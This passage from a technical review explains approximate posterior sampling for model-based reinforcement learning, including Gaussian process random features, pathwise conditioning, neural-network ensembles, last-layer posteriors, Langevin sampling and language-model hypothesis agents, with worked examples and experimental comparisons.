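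The independence assumption also causes errors in averages over many simulated trajectories. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, describe the assumption as an error in earlier work on predicting trajectories. McHutchon (2014), in *Nonlinear Modelling and Control using Gaussian Processes*, had analysed it in the setting of PILCO. He started with the linear system sₕ₊₁ = a·sₕ + b, where a and b are unknown constants, because the effect of the assumption has an exact formula there. The state after one step depends on a and b, so it is correlated with the parameters that determine the next step.

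Suppose b = 0, the starting state is 10, and a has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.2. After two steps, the state is 10a², with mean 8.5 and standard deviation 3.6. The shortcut of redrawing a at the second step lowers the mean to 8.1 and the standard deviation to 2.6.

The shortcut can also overstate the uncertainty. Suppose a is exactly −0.9, b is unknown with standard deviation 1, and the state starts at 0. The state is b after one step and −0.9b + b = 0.1b after two, so most of the error cancels and the standard deviation after two steps is 0.1. If b is drawn independently at each step, the standard deviation is 1.35 instead. McHutchon simulated four randomly generated linear systems, and assuming independence made the predicted spread too small in three and too large in the fourth.

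McHutchon then tried to derive a similar correction for Gaussian processes, which would have let PILCO keep its analytic predictions. The correlation with the unknown parameters has a simple form in the linear system, but in a Gaussian process it depends on the kernel at the states the trajectory visits. He could calculate the mean and variance after two steps from a known starting state. When the starting state was uncertain, it appeared inside a matrix inverse, and he found no way to average over it. Replacing the starting state with its mean sometimes gave reasonable results and sometimes did worse than assuming independence. Sequential sampling avoids this problem because every earlier state in a simulated trajectory is known.

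*Prediction with Approximated Gaussian Process Dynamical Models* proposes a compromise that conditions each draw on only the last m imagined values. The time per step then stays constant, and the simulation is exact for about the first m steps. The variance of each step is never too small, because conditioning on fewer values leaves more uncertainty. The spread of whole trajectories can still be too small, as in the example of the constant unknown offset, since m = 0 is the independence assumption. The limit is also a problem for Thompson sampling, because the sampled dynamics in a region can change when a trajectory returns there after more than m steps, or when a second candidate plan visits it.

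### Is the draw intractable?

Curi and colleagues write that Thompson sampling requires tractable sampling from the posterior over dynamics, which is intractable for Gaussian process models on continuous domains. This is true for any kernel with infinitely many features if a draw has to be a complete function. Vignola and colleagues agree, but add that an agent needs the function only at the finitely many inputs it reaches. Sampling exact values at a few hundred inputs takes little compute, but an exact draw that stays consistent over the hundreds of thousands of inputs in a wide search is impractical.

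Drawing a function from a Gaussian process posterior is not always expensive. A process with a linear kernel has one weight for each state and action coordinate, so the agent can draw a complete function exactly and evaluate it anywhere. Fan and Ming's regret analysis uses a linear kernel.

The statement does not rule out approximate draws for other kernels. When f is smooth, much of the exact calculation goes into values that earlier draws have nearly determined. In the three-step example, the standard deviation fell from 1 to 0.23 by the third draw, and the value at an input surrounded by earlier draws is almost fixed. In the same year as Curi and colleagues' paper, Wilson and colleagues used a finite approximation to draw functions with computation that grows only linearly with the number of inputs. The agent in Flynn and colleagues' navigation experiment also planned with approximate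 draws. Curi and colleagues tested Thompson sampling with an approximate Gaussian process and blamed its poor results on an approximate posterior with too little variety along whole trajectories, which is a separate problem from the computation a draw requires.

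## Approximate function draws: random features and pathwise conditioning

Planning can work with a slightly inaccurate sampled function, as long as every candidate plan is evaluated on the same function and each evaluation takes little compute. A linear model with fixed features meets both conditions, but the squared exponential kernel needs infinitely many features. Random Fourier features approximate the kernel with a finite random sample of them. This works well for draws from the prior but badly for draws from the posterior once data accumulate. Pathwise conditioning avoids this problem by drawing from the prior and then correcting the draw to fit the data.

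### Random Fourier features

A kernel is stationary if it depends only on the difference z − z′, as the squared exponential and Matérn kernels do. By Bochner's theorem, a stationary kernel with variance 1 is an average of cosines:

k(z, z′) = E[ cos(ω · (z − z′)) ]

The distribution of the random frequency vector ω depends on the kernel. For a squared exponential kernel with length scale l, each coordinate of ω is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/l, so a longer length scale means slower waves.

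Rahimi and Recht's method replaces the average with a sample. The agent draws ℓ frequencies ωᵢ, and ℓ phases τᵢ uniformly between 0 and 2π, and defines

φᵢ(z) = √(2/ℓ) · cos(ωᵢ · z + τᵢ)

f(z) = w₁φ₁(z) + … + w_ℓ φ_ℓ(z)

If the weights are independent standard normals, the covariance of f(z) and f(z′) is the sum of the products φᵢ(z)φᵢ(z′). Since 2 cos a · cos b = cos(a − b) + cos(a + b), each product contributes cos(ωᵢ · (z − z′)) and a second cosine that averages to zero over the random phase. The sum therefore estimates k(z, z′) with an error that shrinks like 1/√ℓ. With 1,000 features, the prior variance at an input is typically off by about 0.02, and the covariance between distant inputs, which should be 0, is off by about 0.03.

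The agent draws a function by sampling the feature weights from their Gaussian posterior, using the formula for fixed features. With ℓ features and n records, factoring the matrix takes about ℓ³/3 operations, or n³/3 if n is smaller than ℓ. Evaluating 1,000 features at 200,000 inputs with four coordinates takes about 10⁹ operations, whereas the exact shared draw took 2.7 × 10¹⁵. The agent can again simulate all candidate plans in parallel. Flynn and colleagues' navigation experiment used draws of this kind.

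### Variance starvation

As records accumulate, these draws misstate the uncertainty away from the data, a problem called variance starvation. Wilson and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between the features and the posterior. Cosines suit a stationary process, which behaves the same way everywhere, but a posterior is generally not stationary because its variance is small near the recorded inputs and large elsewhere. Each cosine extends over the whole space, so changing its weight to fit one record also changes f in places the agent has never visited.

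A simplified case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the agent has n almost noise-free records at inputs so far apart that the values of f there are unrelated, and a new input is just as far from all of them. Under the exact posterior, f at the new input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for any n. The finite model has only ℓ unknown weights, and n records fix n combinations of them, which reduces the variance at the new input to about 1 − n/ℓ. The small false covariances also shift the mean from 0 by about √(n/(ℓ − n)) on average. The table gives the results for ℓ = 1,000.

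| Records | Exact standard deviation | Standard deviation with 1,000 features | Typical error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 1 | 0.32 | 3.0 |

With 900 records, the model is wrong by about 3, but its standard deviation is only 0.32. A Thompson sampling agent's draws would therefore all have almost the same false peaks and valleys. Noise and redundancy in the records reduce this effect. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues, 2020) shows it for a squared exponential kernel with 1,000 features and a noise variance of 10⁻⁵. Predictions outside the region with data became more erratic as the number of records rose from 10 to 100 and then to 1,000.

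One way to reduce the false covariances is to take the frequencies and their weights from a numerical integration rule instead of drawing them at random. Mutny and Krause proposed this method, called quadrature Fourier features, in 2018. For smooth kernels on a bounded region, it makes the false covariances tiny with few features. But the rule uses a grid over frequencies, so ten points per coordinate give 10,000 features for four coordinates and a million for six. To avoid this growth, Mutny and Krause assume that f is a sum of functions that each depend on only a few coordinates.

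Other feature sets make a similar trade-off. In a one-dimensional test by Do and colleagues, each extra feature in an eigenfunction expansion of the squared exponential kernel cut the error by a factor of about three. The error fell like 1/ℓ with evenly spread frequencies and like 1/√ℓ with random ones. The eigenfunction expansion needs exponentially more terms as the dimension grows, and Do and colleagues describe a related method, the Hilbert space approximation, as impractical above five dimensions.

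### Correcting a draw from the prior

Random features represent the prior well, so the agent can use them for the prior alone and handle the data by other means. Matheron's rule makes this possible. Let f be a function drawn from the prior, let f(Z) be the list of its values at the n recorded inputs, and let ε be a list of n fresh noise draws with variance σ². Then

f_post(z) = f(z) + k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − f(Z) − ε)

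is a draw from the posterior. The last bracket holds the residuals, which are the differences between the real outcomes y and the outcomes that f would have produced. The rest of the formula spreads each residual to nearby inputs with the same weights that the posterior mean uses.

To prove this, let a = f(z) and let b = f(Z) + ε be an imaginary dataset drawn from the prior. Write a = Sb + c, where S = k(z)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹ and c = a − Sb. This choice of S makes c uncorrelated with b, and therefore independent of b, since the two are jointly Gaussian. Conditioning on b = y, the real data, therefore replaces Sb with Sy and leaves the distribution of c unchanged, so the conditional distribution of a is that of Sy + c = a + S(y − b).

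For example, suppose the kernel variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the agent has observed y = 1 at x₀. The prior draw is 0.2 at x₀ and the noise draw is 0.1, so the residual is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. Dividing by 1 + 0.25 gives 0.56. At a point whose covariance with x₀ is 0.5 and where the prior draw is −0.3, the posterior draw is −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.56 = −0.02. If that covariance were 0, the posterior draw would stay at −0.3, because the observation would carry no information about that point.

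Without the noise draw, the posterior variance at x₀ would be 0.04 instead of the correct 0.2. The draw adds the missing 0.16, which accounts for possible error in the observation.

Geostatisticians have used the rule since the 1970s, and astrophysicists rediscovered it in 1991 for simulating the universe. Georges Matheron never published it, apparently because it seemed too obvious. Used naively, the rule saves nothing, since drawing f exactly at all the inputs takes more computation than the standard recipe. Wilson and colleagues combined it with an approximate prior draw made of ℓ random cosines:

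f_post(z) = Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ(z) + Σⱼ vⱼ k(z, zⱼ), with v = (K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − f(Z) − ε)

The second sum has one kernel function for each recorded input zⱼ. Each function fades to zero away from its centre, unlike a cosine, so its correction stays local. In the simplified case above, the mean at the distant input is 0 and the variance is within a few hundredths of 1, no matter how many records the agent has.

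The average of these draws is exactly the posterior mean, so the random features introduce error only in their spread. Wilson and colleagues prove that, for noise-free records and suitable features, this error vanishes as the exact posterior variance shrinks to zero everywhere. Far from the data, the error stays the same size until the agent adds features, which matters because a Thompson sampling agent tends to visit places without data. But the computation per draw grows only linearly in ℓ, so it is practical for the agent to add features as it goes.

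### Tests against exact sampling

Wilson and colleagues used 100,000 draws at 1,024 random inputs to compare random features alone and pathwise conditioning with the exact posterior. They gave both methods the same total number of features and kernel functions, and measured error by the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution has to move to match the other. The error from random features alone tended to grow with the number of observations, and more so in higher dimensions, while the error from pathwise draws stayed level or fell. Do and colleagues found the same pattern on a one-dimensional test function with 2,000 features and between 4 and 1,024 observations.

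Wilson and colleagues tested Thompson sampling in the simplest setting, minimizing unknown functions drawn from a Matérn prior that the agent knew. One agent sampled exact joint values at 2,048 promising points and picked the lowest. The other two drew whole functions, one with random features alone and one by pathwise conditioning, and followed the gradient downhill from 32 starting points.

The exact agent did well in two dimensions but fell behind in higher dimensions because it could not use gradients. The random-feature agent was competitive only while it had many more features than observations. Otherwise, it often did worse than simple baselines, including random search. The pathwise agent matched or beat the others in every reported case. The agents always had the correct prior, so the test isolates the quality of the draws from the problem of choosing a kernel.

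In a third experiment, Wilson and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to the transitions of a standard neuron model with two state variables and an electric current as the control input. They then used the learned dynamics to generate 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps each. Exact step-by-step sampling took 10 hours, while pathwise draws took 20 seconds with similar accuracy. The speedup would be larger still for planning, where all candidates share one function.

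They also tested pathwise draws in a control loop on the cart-pole swing-up, where a cart moves along a track to swing a hinged pole upright and balance it. PILCO with its usual Gaussian approximation solved the standard version within a few episodes. When the starting states were much more spread out, it failed to learn a useful policy, but the version with pathwise draws still learned one. Pathwise draws also simulated thousands of trajectories in the time the Gaussian approximation took for one pass.

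It was less stable, though. After solving the task, it was more likely to lose the solution in the next round of training, and its latest policy was often much worse than the one with the highest predicted reward so far. Wilson and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they suggest that the Gaussian approximation favours smoother dynamics and policies, which may make training more robust.

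In the cart-pole experiments, the agent drew new functions before each of its 5,000 policy updates per round. The resulting policy was therefore the best on average, which is greedy exploitation rather than Thompson sampling. A posterior sampling agent would keep one function for all 5,000 updates and for the real episode that follows. This small change would reduce computation, but the cart-pole experiments did not test how well such an agent would explore.

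### The cost of more data

In pathwise conditioning, the cubic-time step depends on the number of recorded data points n rather than the number of inputs the planner queries. The agent factors the n × n matrix K + σ²I once, and each later evaluation takes work proportional to ℓ + n. As in the exact recipe, further draws and other state coordinates can reuse the factor.

When there are many records, it is common to summarise them with m inducing points, which are chosen inputs together with a joint distribution over the values of f there. To sample a function, the agent draws the m values from that distribution and corrects the prior draw to pass through them. The table gives the number of operations for one function that the planner evaluates at 200,000 four-dimensional inputs, using 1,000 random features. The last row excludes fitting the inducing points.

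| Method | 2,000 recorded transitions | 200,000 recorded transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact draw | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Pathwise draw | 6 × 10⁹ | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Pathwise draw with 1,000 inducing points | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁹ |

With 2,000 transitions, or ten episodes of 200 steps, a pathwise draw takes a few thousandths of a second at a trillion operations per second. With 200,000 transitions, it takes about 44 minutes from scratch. As long as the kernel stays fixed, the agent can extend the old factor by 200 rows after each episode, which takes about eight seconds, but it must still store a matrix of at least 160 gigabytes.

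Inducing points lose some information, but they work well when many records are near-duplicates, as often happens when a robot repeats a movement. In tests on functions of four variables, Wilson and colleagues used a quarter as many inducing points as observations. Corrections built from that many kernel functions were consistently more accurate than corrections built from the same number of random features, and considerably faster when there were far fewer inducing points than observations.

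Another approach is to solve for v without factoring the matrix. The right v minimises the quadratic function ½vᵀ(K + σ²I)v − vᵀr, where r is the list of residuals, so an iterative method can approximate it. In Wilson and colleagues' tests, conjugate gradients, a classic iterative method, was slower than the exact solution on small datasets but faster on larger ones.

Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, uses stochastic gradient descent instead. It processes small random batches of data, so it never has to store the whole matrix. The thesis uses this method to sample from a linear approximation of an image classifier with 25 million weights and 1.2 million training images. A dynamics model with a million transitions is a smaller problem, but a posterior sampling agent would have to solve it again in every episode.

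### Which dynamics this makes practical

For a system with a handful of state and action coordinates, smooth dynamics and a few thousand transitions, pathwise conditioning largely solves the sampling problem. The agent can draw a function that closely follows the exact posterior, evaluate it anywhere and differentiate it. Finding the best policy for that function is then the harder step. Control engineers are also combining function sampling with planning. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) cites a 2024 method that builds efficient sampling into sequential quadratic programming, which solves a nonlinear planning problem as a series of simpler ones.

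High dimension is a bigger problem for learning the dynamics than for drawing functions from the posterior. Radji and Maillard (2026), in *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning*, use random Fourier features to compute an exploration bonus for an optimistic agent, and they note that the number of features needed grows only linearly with the number of coordinates. For a region ten length scales across, the bound they use requires about 93,000 features with 4 coordinates and 440,000 with 24 to keep every covariance within 0.1 of its true value with 99% probability. These numbers are computationally feasible, and the bound is conservative. The amount of data needed grows much faster, since a grid with only two points per coordinate has 17 million points in 24 dimensions. If the agent has visited only a small part of the space, even an accurate draw will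 mostly reflect the prior.

The choice of kernel therefore matters more as draws become more accurate. Random Fourier features also require a stationary kernel, which assumes that f is equally smooth everywhere. Wilson and colleagues point out that the eigenfunction expansion covers non-stationary kernels, but its terms often have no convenient formula and must be computed numerically.

Contact violates the smoothness assumption. Suppose f jumps from 0 to 1 when a foot touches the floor, and the agent has one noise-free record on each side of the jump, a tenth of a length scale apart. Under a squared exponential kernel with variance 1, a difference of 1 over that distance is a ten-standard-deviation event. The posterior can fit it only with a steep slope, which carries the posterior mean up to about 6.3 one length scale past the jump. More records there would pull the mean down, but until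 the agent collects them, its draws centre on this false peak, and a planner will steer towards it if high values of f bring reward. Random features and pathwise conditioning reproduce the error because the exact posterior contains it. Neural networks represent abrupt changes more easily, but the posterior over their weights has no closed formula.

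## Approximate posteriors when the model is a neural network

Let f_w be the dynamics function that a network with weights w computes. Bayes' rule gives the posterior over the weights:

p(w | D) = p(w) · Π p(s′ | s, a, w) / Z, with Z = ∫ p(v) · Π p(s′ | s, a, v) dv

For any single w, the agent can calculate the numerator by running the network on every recorded transition, but Z requires an integral over all possible weights. If f is linear in w, the logarithm of the numerator is quadratic, so the posterior is Gaussian and Z has a formula. In a network, the weights of one layer multiply the outputs of the layer before it, so the logarithm is not quadratic and Z has no known formula. Numerical integration is also infeasible, because trying ten values for each weight in a tiny network of 1,000 weights would mean evaluating 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

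The posterior can also cause problems by having several peaks. For example, the one-hidden-unit network f(z) = w₂·tanh(w₁z) computes the same function when both weights change sign. With a symmetric prior, its posterior therefore has two equal peaks, and the average of that posterior is a network with zero weights, which predicts 0 everywhere. Peaks that represent the same function are harmless in themselves, but a large network can also have peaks for different functions that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere. A Thompson sampling agent explores by sometimes drawing one of these functions and sometimes another.

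*Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) considers two standard approximations. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around one peak of the posterior, so it misses any others. Its computation also grows with the square of the number of weights, and for a million weights the covariance matrix alone would take 8 terabytes. Markov chain methods avoid computing the normalizing constant Z because they need only ratios of the likelihood times the prior, but Lu and Van Roy judged them too slow for complex models.

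### Ensembles

Their own proposal, ensemble sampling, keeps m networks and treats them as m draws from the posterior:

1. Draw starting weights w̃ⱼ from the prior for each network j.
2. For every recorded outcome yᵢ and every network j, draw noise εᵢⱼ with the same variance σ² as the aleatoric noise. Network j keeps this noise permanently.
3. Train network j by gradient descent to minimise (1/σ²) Σᵢ (yᵢ + εᵢⱼ − f_w(zᵢ))² + (w − w̃ⱼ)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (w − w̃ⱼ), where Σ₀ is the prior covariance of the weights.
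4. Pick one network uniformly at random and act as though it were correct.

In a bandit, the agent picks again at every step. With learned dynamics, it picks once per episode.

The toy car's linear model, with one unknown weight w, noise variance 0.1 and one recorded distance of 0.5, shows why this can work. Minimising the loss gives w = (10 × (0.5 + ε) + w̃)/11. Over random draws of ε and w̃, w has mean 0.45 and variance 0.09, which is exactly the posterior. Without the noise ε, the variance would be only 0.008, and the members' weights would be far too close together. Pathwise conditioning uses the same trick.

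For neural networks, an ensemble is not guaranteed to match the posterior. PETS and many other agents use a simpler version that trains each network on a dataset resampled with replacement, which leaves out any given record about 37% of the time. This version has no prior term, so where the agent has no data, its networks differ mainly because they started from different random weights.

Lu and Van Roy tested ensemble sampling on bandits with 100 actions whose rewards came from networks drawn from the agent's prior. When the true network was a single neuron, an ensemble of ten models had lower regret than the best-tuned ε-greedy agent, and an ensemble of 50 had regret lower by orders of magnitude. When the true network had two layers, an ensemble of moderate size also did clearly better, while dropout, which switches off random units and treats each resulting network as a posterior sample,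 did worse than ε-greedy. The prior was correct in every test and each decision was a single step, so the results do not show how well ensembles work for long plans or with a bad prior.

Drawing a model from an ensemble takes no computation, but training and storage grow in proportion to m, so most agents use few networks.

### What a small ensemble misses

Suppose the best region is one the agent has never visited, and a model drawn from the posterior has a 10% chance of being optimistic enough about that region for its optimal policy to go there. If the agent learns nothing relevant in the meantime, 20 independent posterior draws all miss the region with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. An ensemble of five networks, each an independent posterior draw, misses it with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If all five miss it, choosing among them again cannot help. Only retraining can change the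 networks, and new data from elsewhere may barely change their predictions about the unvisited region.

Reducing the probability that no network is optimistic to 1% takes 44 networks if each draw has a 10% chance of being optimistic, and 459 if the chance is 1%. If one network in an ensemble of five is optimistic, the agent picks it after five episodes on average, while exact sampling with a 10% chance per draw takes ten. A small ensemble therefore succeeds quickly in some runs and fails permanently in others, whereas exact sampling succeeds after a moderate delay in every run.

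Theorists have worked out the required ensemble size for linear bandits, in which action x has mean reward x·θ and θ has d unknown weights. Lu and Van Roy published a bound in 2017, but Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, list its proof as incorrect. They prove that over T decisions, an ensemble whose size grows like d log T matches the known regret rate of Thompson sampling, d^(3/2)·√T up to logarithms. The constant is too large for practical use. With d = 10, 10,000 decisions and an allowed failure probability of a few per cent, the theorem requires about 276,000 models, or about 28 per decision.

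They also prove that d/2 or fewer models can give regret that grows in proportion to T. This can happen when the actions fill a ball of radius 1, because the agent then always acts in the direction of the chosen model's weights. These directions start in the space spanned by the m initial draws, and each update adds only multiples of past actions, so the agent never leaves that space. With five models and ten dimensions, a randomly oriented θ of length 1 has on average half of its squared length outside the space, and the agent loses at least 0.29 per decision on average, compared with a maximum reward of 1.

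Redrawing the ensemble's perturbations reduces the number of models required. Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, redraw them all, roughly speaking, whenever the data about some direction have doubled. An ensemble with size of order d log d + d log log T then achieves the same regret rate. For d = 10 and T = 10,000, that is about half of d log T, ignoring constants, and the agent needs at most 37 refreshes. In their experiments, regret was comparable to that of other randomised methods with far fewer models. A refresh takes little computation for a linear model, but for neural networks it would mean retraining every member from new starting weights and new noise, which ensembles are supposed to avoid. Janz and colleagues leave nonlinear models as an open question, so we cannot yet use this theory to determine how many dynamics networks an agent needs.

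### Uncertainty in the last layer only

The last layer of most networks is linear, so the output is a weighted sum of the features φ(z) that the earlier layers compute. If the agent treats those features as fixed, the posterior over the last layer's weights is Gaussian, and the agent can draw from it as it would for any linear model. This method ignores uncertainty about the features. If the earlier layers give an untried motor command the same features as a well-tested one, every draw predicts the same distance for both, and the agent has no reason to try the new one.

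Fan and Ming used this approach in MPC-PSRL in 2021. The agent trains networks for the dynamics and the reward, with the architecture from PETS, and draws last-layer weights once per episode. It uses that draw to replan at every step with the planning method from PETS. After the episode, the agent retrains the networks, recomputes the features of every recorded transition and updates the posterior. With k features and n records, the posterior update takes about k²n + k³ operations. For 24 features and 15,000 records that is about 9 million, while a Gaussian process would need about 10¹² to factor its matrix. Fan and Ming kept the feature layer about as wide as the number of state and action coordinates. But with 24 features, each output has only 24 unknown weights, so a few dozen informative records can remove most of the uncertainty, even in states the agent has never visited.

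MPC-PSRL was tested on a cart-pole and a pendulum, with and without added noise, and on a simulated robot arm with seven joints that had to reach for or push objects. The baselines were two model-based methods, PETS and MBPO, which trains a policy on short simulated episodes, and two model-free methods, SAC and DDPG. Averaged over five runs per task, MPC-PSRL learned faster than the model-based baselines on the noisy tasks. Without noise and with known rewards, all the model-based agents did about equally well. On the arm, with known rewards, MPC-PSRL learned faster than PETS and MBPO in both tasks and ended with a better policy for reaching. With unknown rewards, it beat the methods that did not need known rewards and matched SAC's final performance.

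Fan and Ming attribute the advantage to a better representation of uncertainty. But MPC-PSRL differs from PETS both in its posterior and in acting on one draw instead of an average, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

#### Posterior sampling on Atari games

*Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sasso, Conserva and Rauber, 2023) extends the last-layer method to agents that see only screen images. Its agent, PSDRL, compresses each image into a short list of numbers called a latent state. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, predicts the next latent state and the reward, and another network predicts when the episode ends. The agent keeps a Gaussian posterior over the weights in the last layer of the recurrent model and samples new weights at fixed intervals instead of once per episode. It plans by training a value network on the sampled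 model's predictions to estimate the future reward from each latent state.

They tested it on 55 Atari games with a million steps per game and three random seeds. Two of the baselines, Bootstrapped DQN with randomised priors and Successor Uncertainties, keep an approximate posterior over value functions without a dynamics model. The third, DreamerV2, was then a leading model-based agent. Scores are scaled so that 0% is a random player's score. In the first two rows, 100% is a professional player's score, and in the others it is the human world record.

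| Score | PSDRL | DreamerV2 | Bootstrapped DQN | Successor Uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, relative to a professional | 23% | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Mean, relative to a professional | 58% | 100% | 0% | 21% |
| Mean, relative to the record | 6% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with each game capped at 100% | 6% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

PSDRL clearly beat both agents without a dynamics model, but the comparison with DreamerV2 depends on the measure. A few games can dominate the mean. For example, nearly all of Successor Uncertainties' 21% comes from one game, Berzerk.

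Sasso and colleagues also compared their agent with an otherwise identical one that used ε-greedy exploration instead of posterior sampling, which is a cleaner test than the comparison with DreamerV2. In Freeway, a game with rare rewards, posterior sampling quickly found the optimal policy. With ε-greedy exploration, the agent settled on a worse policy if it reduced its random actions early, and learned much later if it reduced them slowly.

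#### Recency bias and status quo bias

Using one draw at a time caused two problems that smaller agents had avoided. The image compressor keeps changing as it learns, so the agent has to recompute the posterior from stored transitions, and it can store only a limited number. If these all come from a long stretch without rewards, the posterior no longer reflects earlier successes, which Sasso and colleagues call recency bias. They address it with continual planning, which starts the value network for each new draw from the one trained for the previous draw, so that earlier discoveries are retained.

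A short round of training on a newly sampled model may barely change the value network, so the agent can ignore the new sample, a problem called status quo bias. To reduce this bias, the agent uses the sampled model to predict each action's reward and next state, adds the value network's estimate for that next state, and takes the action with the highest total.

In the corridor, this one-step lookahead works well if the agent does not know which button goes right but the value network already gives higher values to the right. The sampled model then determines which button the agent presses. If the agent does not know which end has the reward, the sampled model changes only the predicted reward next to the ends, so in the middle the agent follows values left over from earlier sampled models. Looking several steps ahead would reduce the bias but take more computation.

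Sasso and colleagues compared continual planning with starting a new value network for every draw. The agent learned more slowly with new networks, even though they received four times as many training iterations and raised total computation by about 60%. PSDRL therefore follows a policy that is a compromise between its current and past draws, and the regret theorems do not cover such a policy.

Both agents are now dated. By 2026, DreamerV3 had replaced DreamerV2 as a starting point for new work. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) improved the scores and sample efficiency of DreamerV3 and STORM, another recent agent, by training the dynamics model to favour rewarding outcomes, which requires no posterior or other estimate of uncertainty. Another line of work kept posterior sampling and re-examined how the agent turns a sampled model into a policy.

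### Why copying the exact rule can fail

Exact posterior sampling always follows the optimal policy of the sampled model. Wang, Chen and Murphy (2024), in *Model-based Policy Optimization under Approximate Bayesian Inference*, point out that this can be a poor choice when the posterior is approximate. Suppose there are two models, A and B, with exact posterior probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Probability matching would use A's best policy two-thirds of the time. If the approximate posterior puts all its weight on B, an agent that copies the exact rule always uses B's best policy and never tries A's, which is more likely to be best. An agent that draws B but still chooses A's policy two-thirds of the time recovers the right probabilities despite its bad posterior.

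This proves only that a better rule exists, because the agent in the example would need to know the exact posterior to choose the proportions. In Wang and colleagues' practical version, each training example for a policy is a real transition with probability λ and otherwise one simulated by the policy's model. With λ = 0, the agent relies on the sampled model alone, as in the exact rule, and with λ = 1 it ignores the model. Wang and colleagues guarantee that the best λ is at least as good as λ = 0, which holds because 0 is one of the options. But in their experiment on a cart-pole swing-up with rare rewards, regret was lowest for λ around 0.4 or 0.5 and highest for λ = 0.

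PS-MBPO, an agent based on MBPO, trains up to five dynamics networks with up to five policies each, and picks one of the policies at random at the start of each episode. Training 25 policies takes much more computation than training one. Two policies for the same model can also differ simply because they started from different weights, so part of the exploration comes from imperfect policy training and would disappear with an exact planner.

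Wang and colleagues compared the method with MBPO, PETS, SLBO and SAC on seven simulated robot tasks, with ten random seeds each. It learned faster than MBPO on all seven. On a one-legged hopping robot, it reached an average reward of 3,500 after about 40,000 iterations, while MBPO needed about 150,000. A variant that more often picks policies with high past returns performed even better on the three tasks with rare rewards.

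Another experiment tested whether the gain came merely from having more networks. Performance dropped sharply when the agent averaged its policies' action distributions instead of picking one policy, and adding policies helped only when it picked one. Since everything else in the agent stayed the same, this is the most direct evidence among these neural methods that acting on a single draw matters.

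### Noisy gradient descent

Langevin sampling turns the training procedure itself into a sampler. Let L(w) be the negative logarithm of the posterior's numerator. Ordinary training moves w downhill on L, and Langevin sampling adds noise to every step:

w ← w − η∇L(w) + √(2η)·ξ

Here η is the step size and ξ is a vector of fresh standard normal numbers. If the steps are small and there are enough of them, the weights spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the agent can use their current values as a draw. In the toy car example, where the posterior variance is 0.091, a step size of 0.01 gives a variance of 0.096, about 6% too high. A smaller η reduces the error but requires more steps. The formula doesn't use Z, and each step takes about as much work as a training step.

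The method can miss separate peaks of the posterior. Moving from one peak to another requires a long run of unlikely noise, so a chain may stay near its starting peak throughout the agent's life and produce draws that vary too little.

Several researchers have proved regret bounds for Langevin versions of posterior sampling. *Posterior Sampling with Delayed Feedback for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) uses Langevin steps to avoid the heavy computation of sampling from a high-dimensional Gaussian and bounds the worst-case regret, but it samples value functions instead of dynamics. *Isoperimetry is All We Need* (2024) gives a sublinear regret bound for posterior distributions that satisfy isoperimetry, a condition that rules out narrow bottlenecks between regions of high probability. Separate peaks are a problem because they create such bottlenecks.

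*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Deep Gaussian Processes* (Gadd, Heinonen and colleagues, 2020) used a related sampler with momentum for a dynamics model built from a chain of Gaussian processes. The model can represent contact better than a single Gaussian process, and the agent learned quickly on a simulated running robot, a task on which earlier Gaussian process agents had failed. The planner draws five functions and evaluates every candidate plan on each, so it compares plans on the same function, as Thompson sampling requires. However, it then averages over the five, which makes the agent greedy. Keeping one draw for an episode instead would be a small change, but the paper did not test it.

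### Judging a network by its joint predictions

An epistemic neural network takes a random number or vector u, called an epistemic index, as an extra input. Drawing u once and holding it fixed for an episode gives one sampled model. An ensemble is the special case in which u identifies one network in the ensemble. Researchers can use this definition to compare all these approximate posteriors by the accuracy of their joint predictions.

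The 2021 paper *Epistemic Neural Networks*, which introduced the idea, also proposed the epinet, a small network that takes u as an input and adds its output to that of a conventional network. Adding an epinet gave better joint predictions than ensembles of hundreds of networks, with far less computation. If this result held for dynamics models, it would remove much of the reason to use only five networks. Good joint predictions on standard test data would still not be enough, because planning favors the inputs where a model is least reliable.

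### Language models that propose a hypothesis

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, replace the numerical posterior with a text that describes what the agent knows and how uncertain it is. One language model uses this text to write a plausible hypothesis about the environment, a second acts for an episode as though the hypothesis were true, and a third rewrites the text based on the record of the episode. In the word game Wordle, the hypothesis is a possible target word, so the agent need not describe how the environment responds to every guess.

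On Wordle and on a combination lock with 720 codes, the agent needed fewer attempts than three other designs for language-model agents. On a bandit with five actions, it did slightly better than ordinary Thompson sampling over 100 steps, but only when the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, was 1.2. At a temperature of 1 or lower, it mostly named the action with the most successes so far, like a greedy agent. The method's main weakness is therefore that a language model asked for a random guess may return its most probable one, so its hypotheses are not guaranteed to have the right probabilities.

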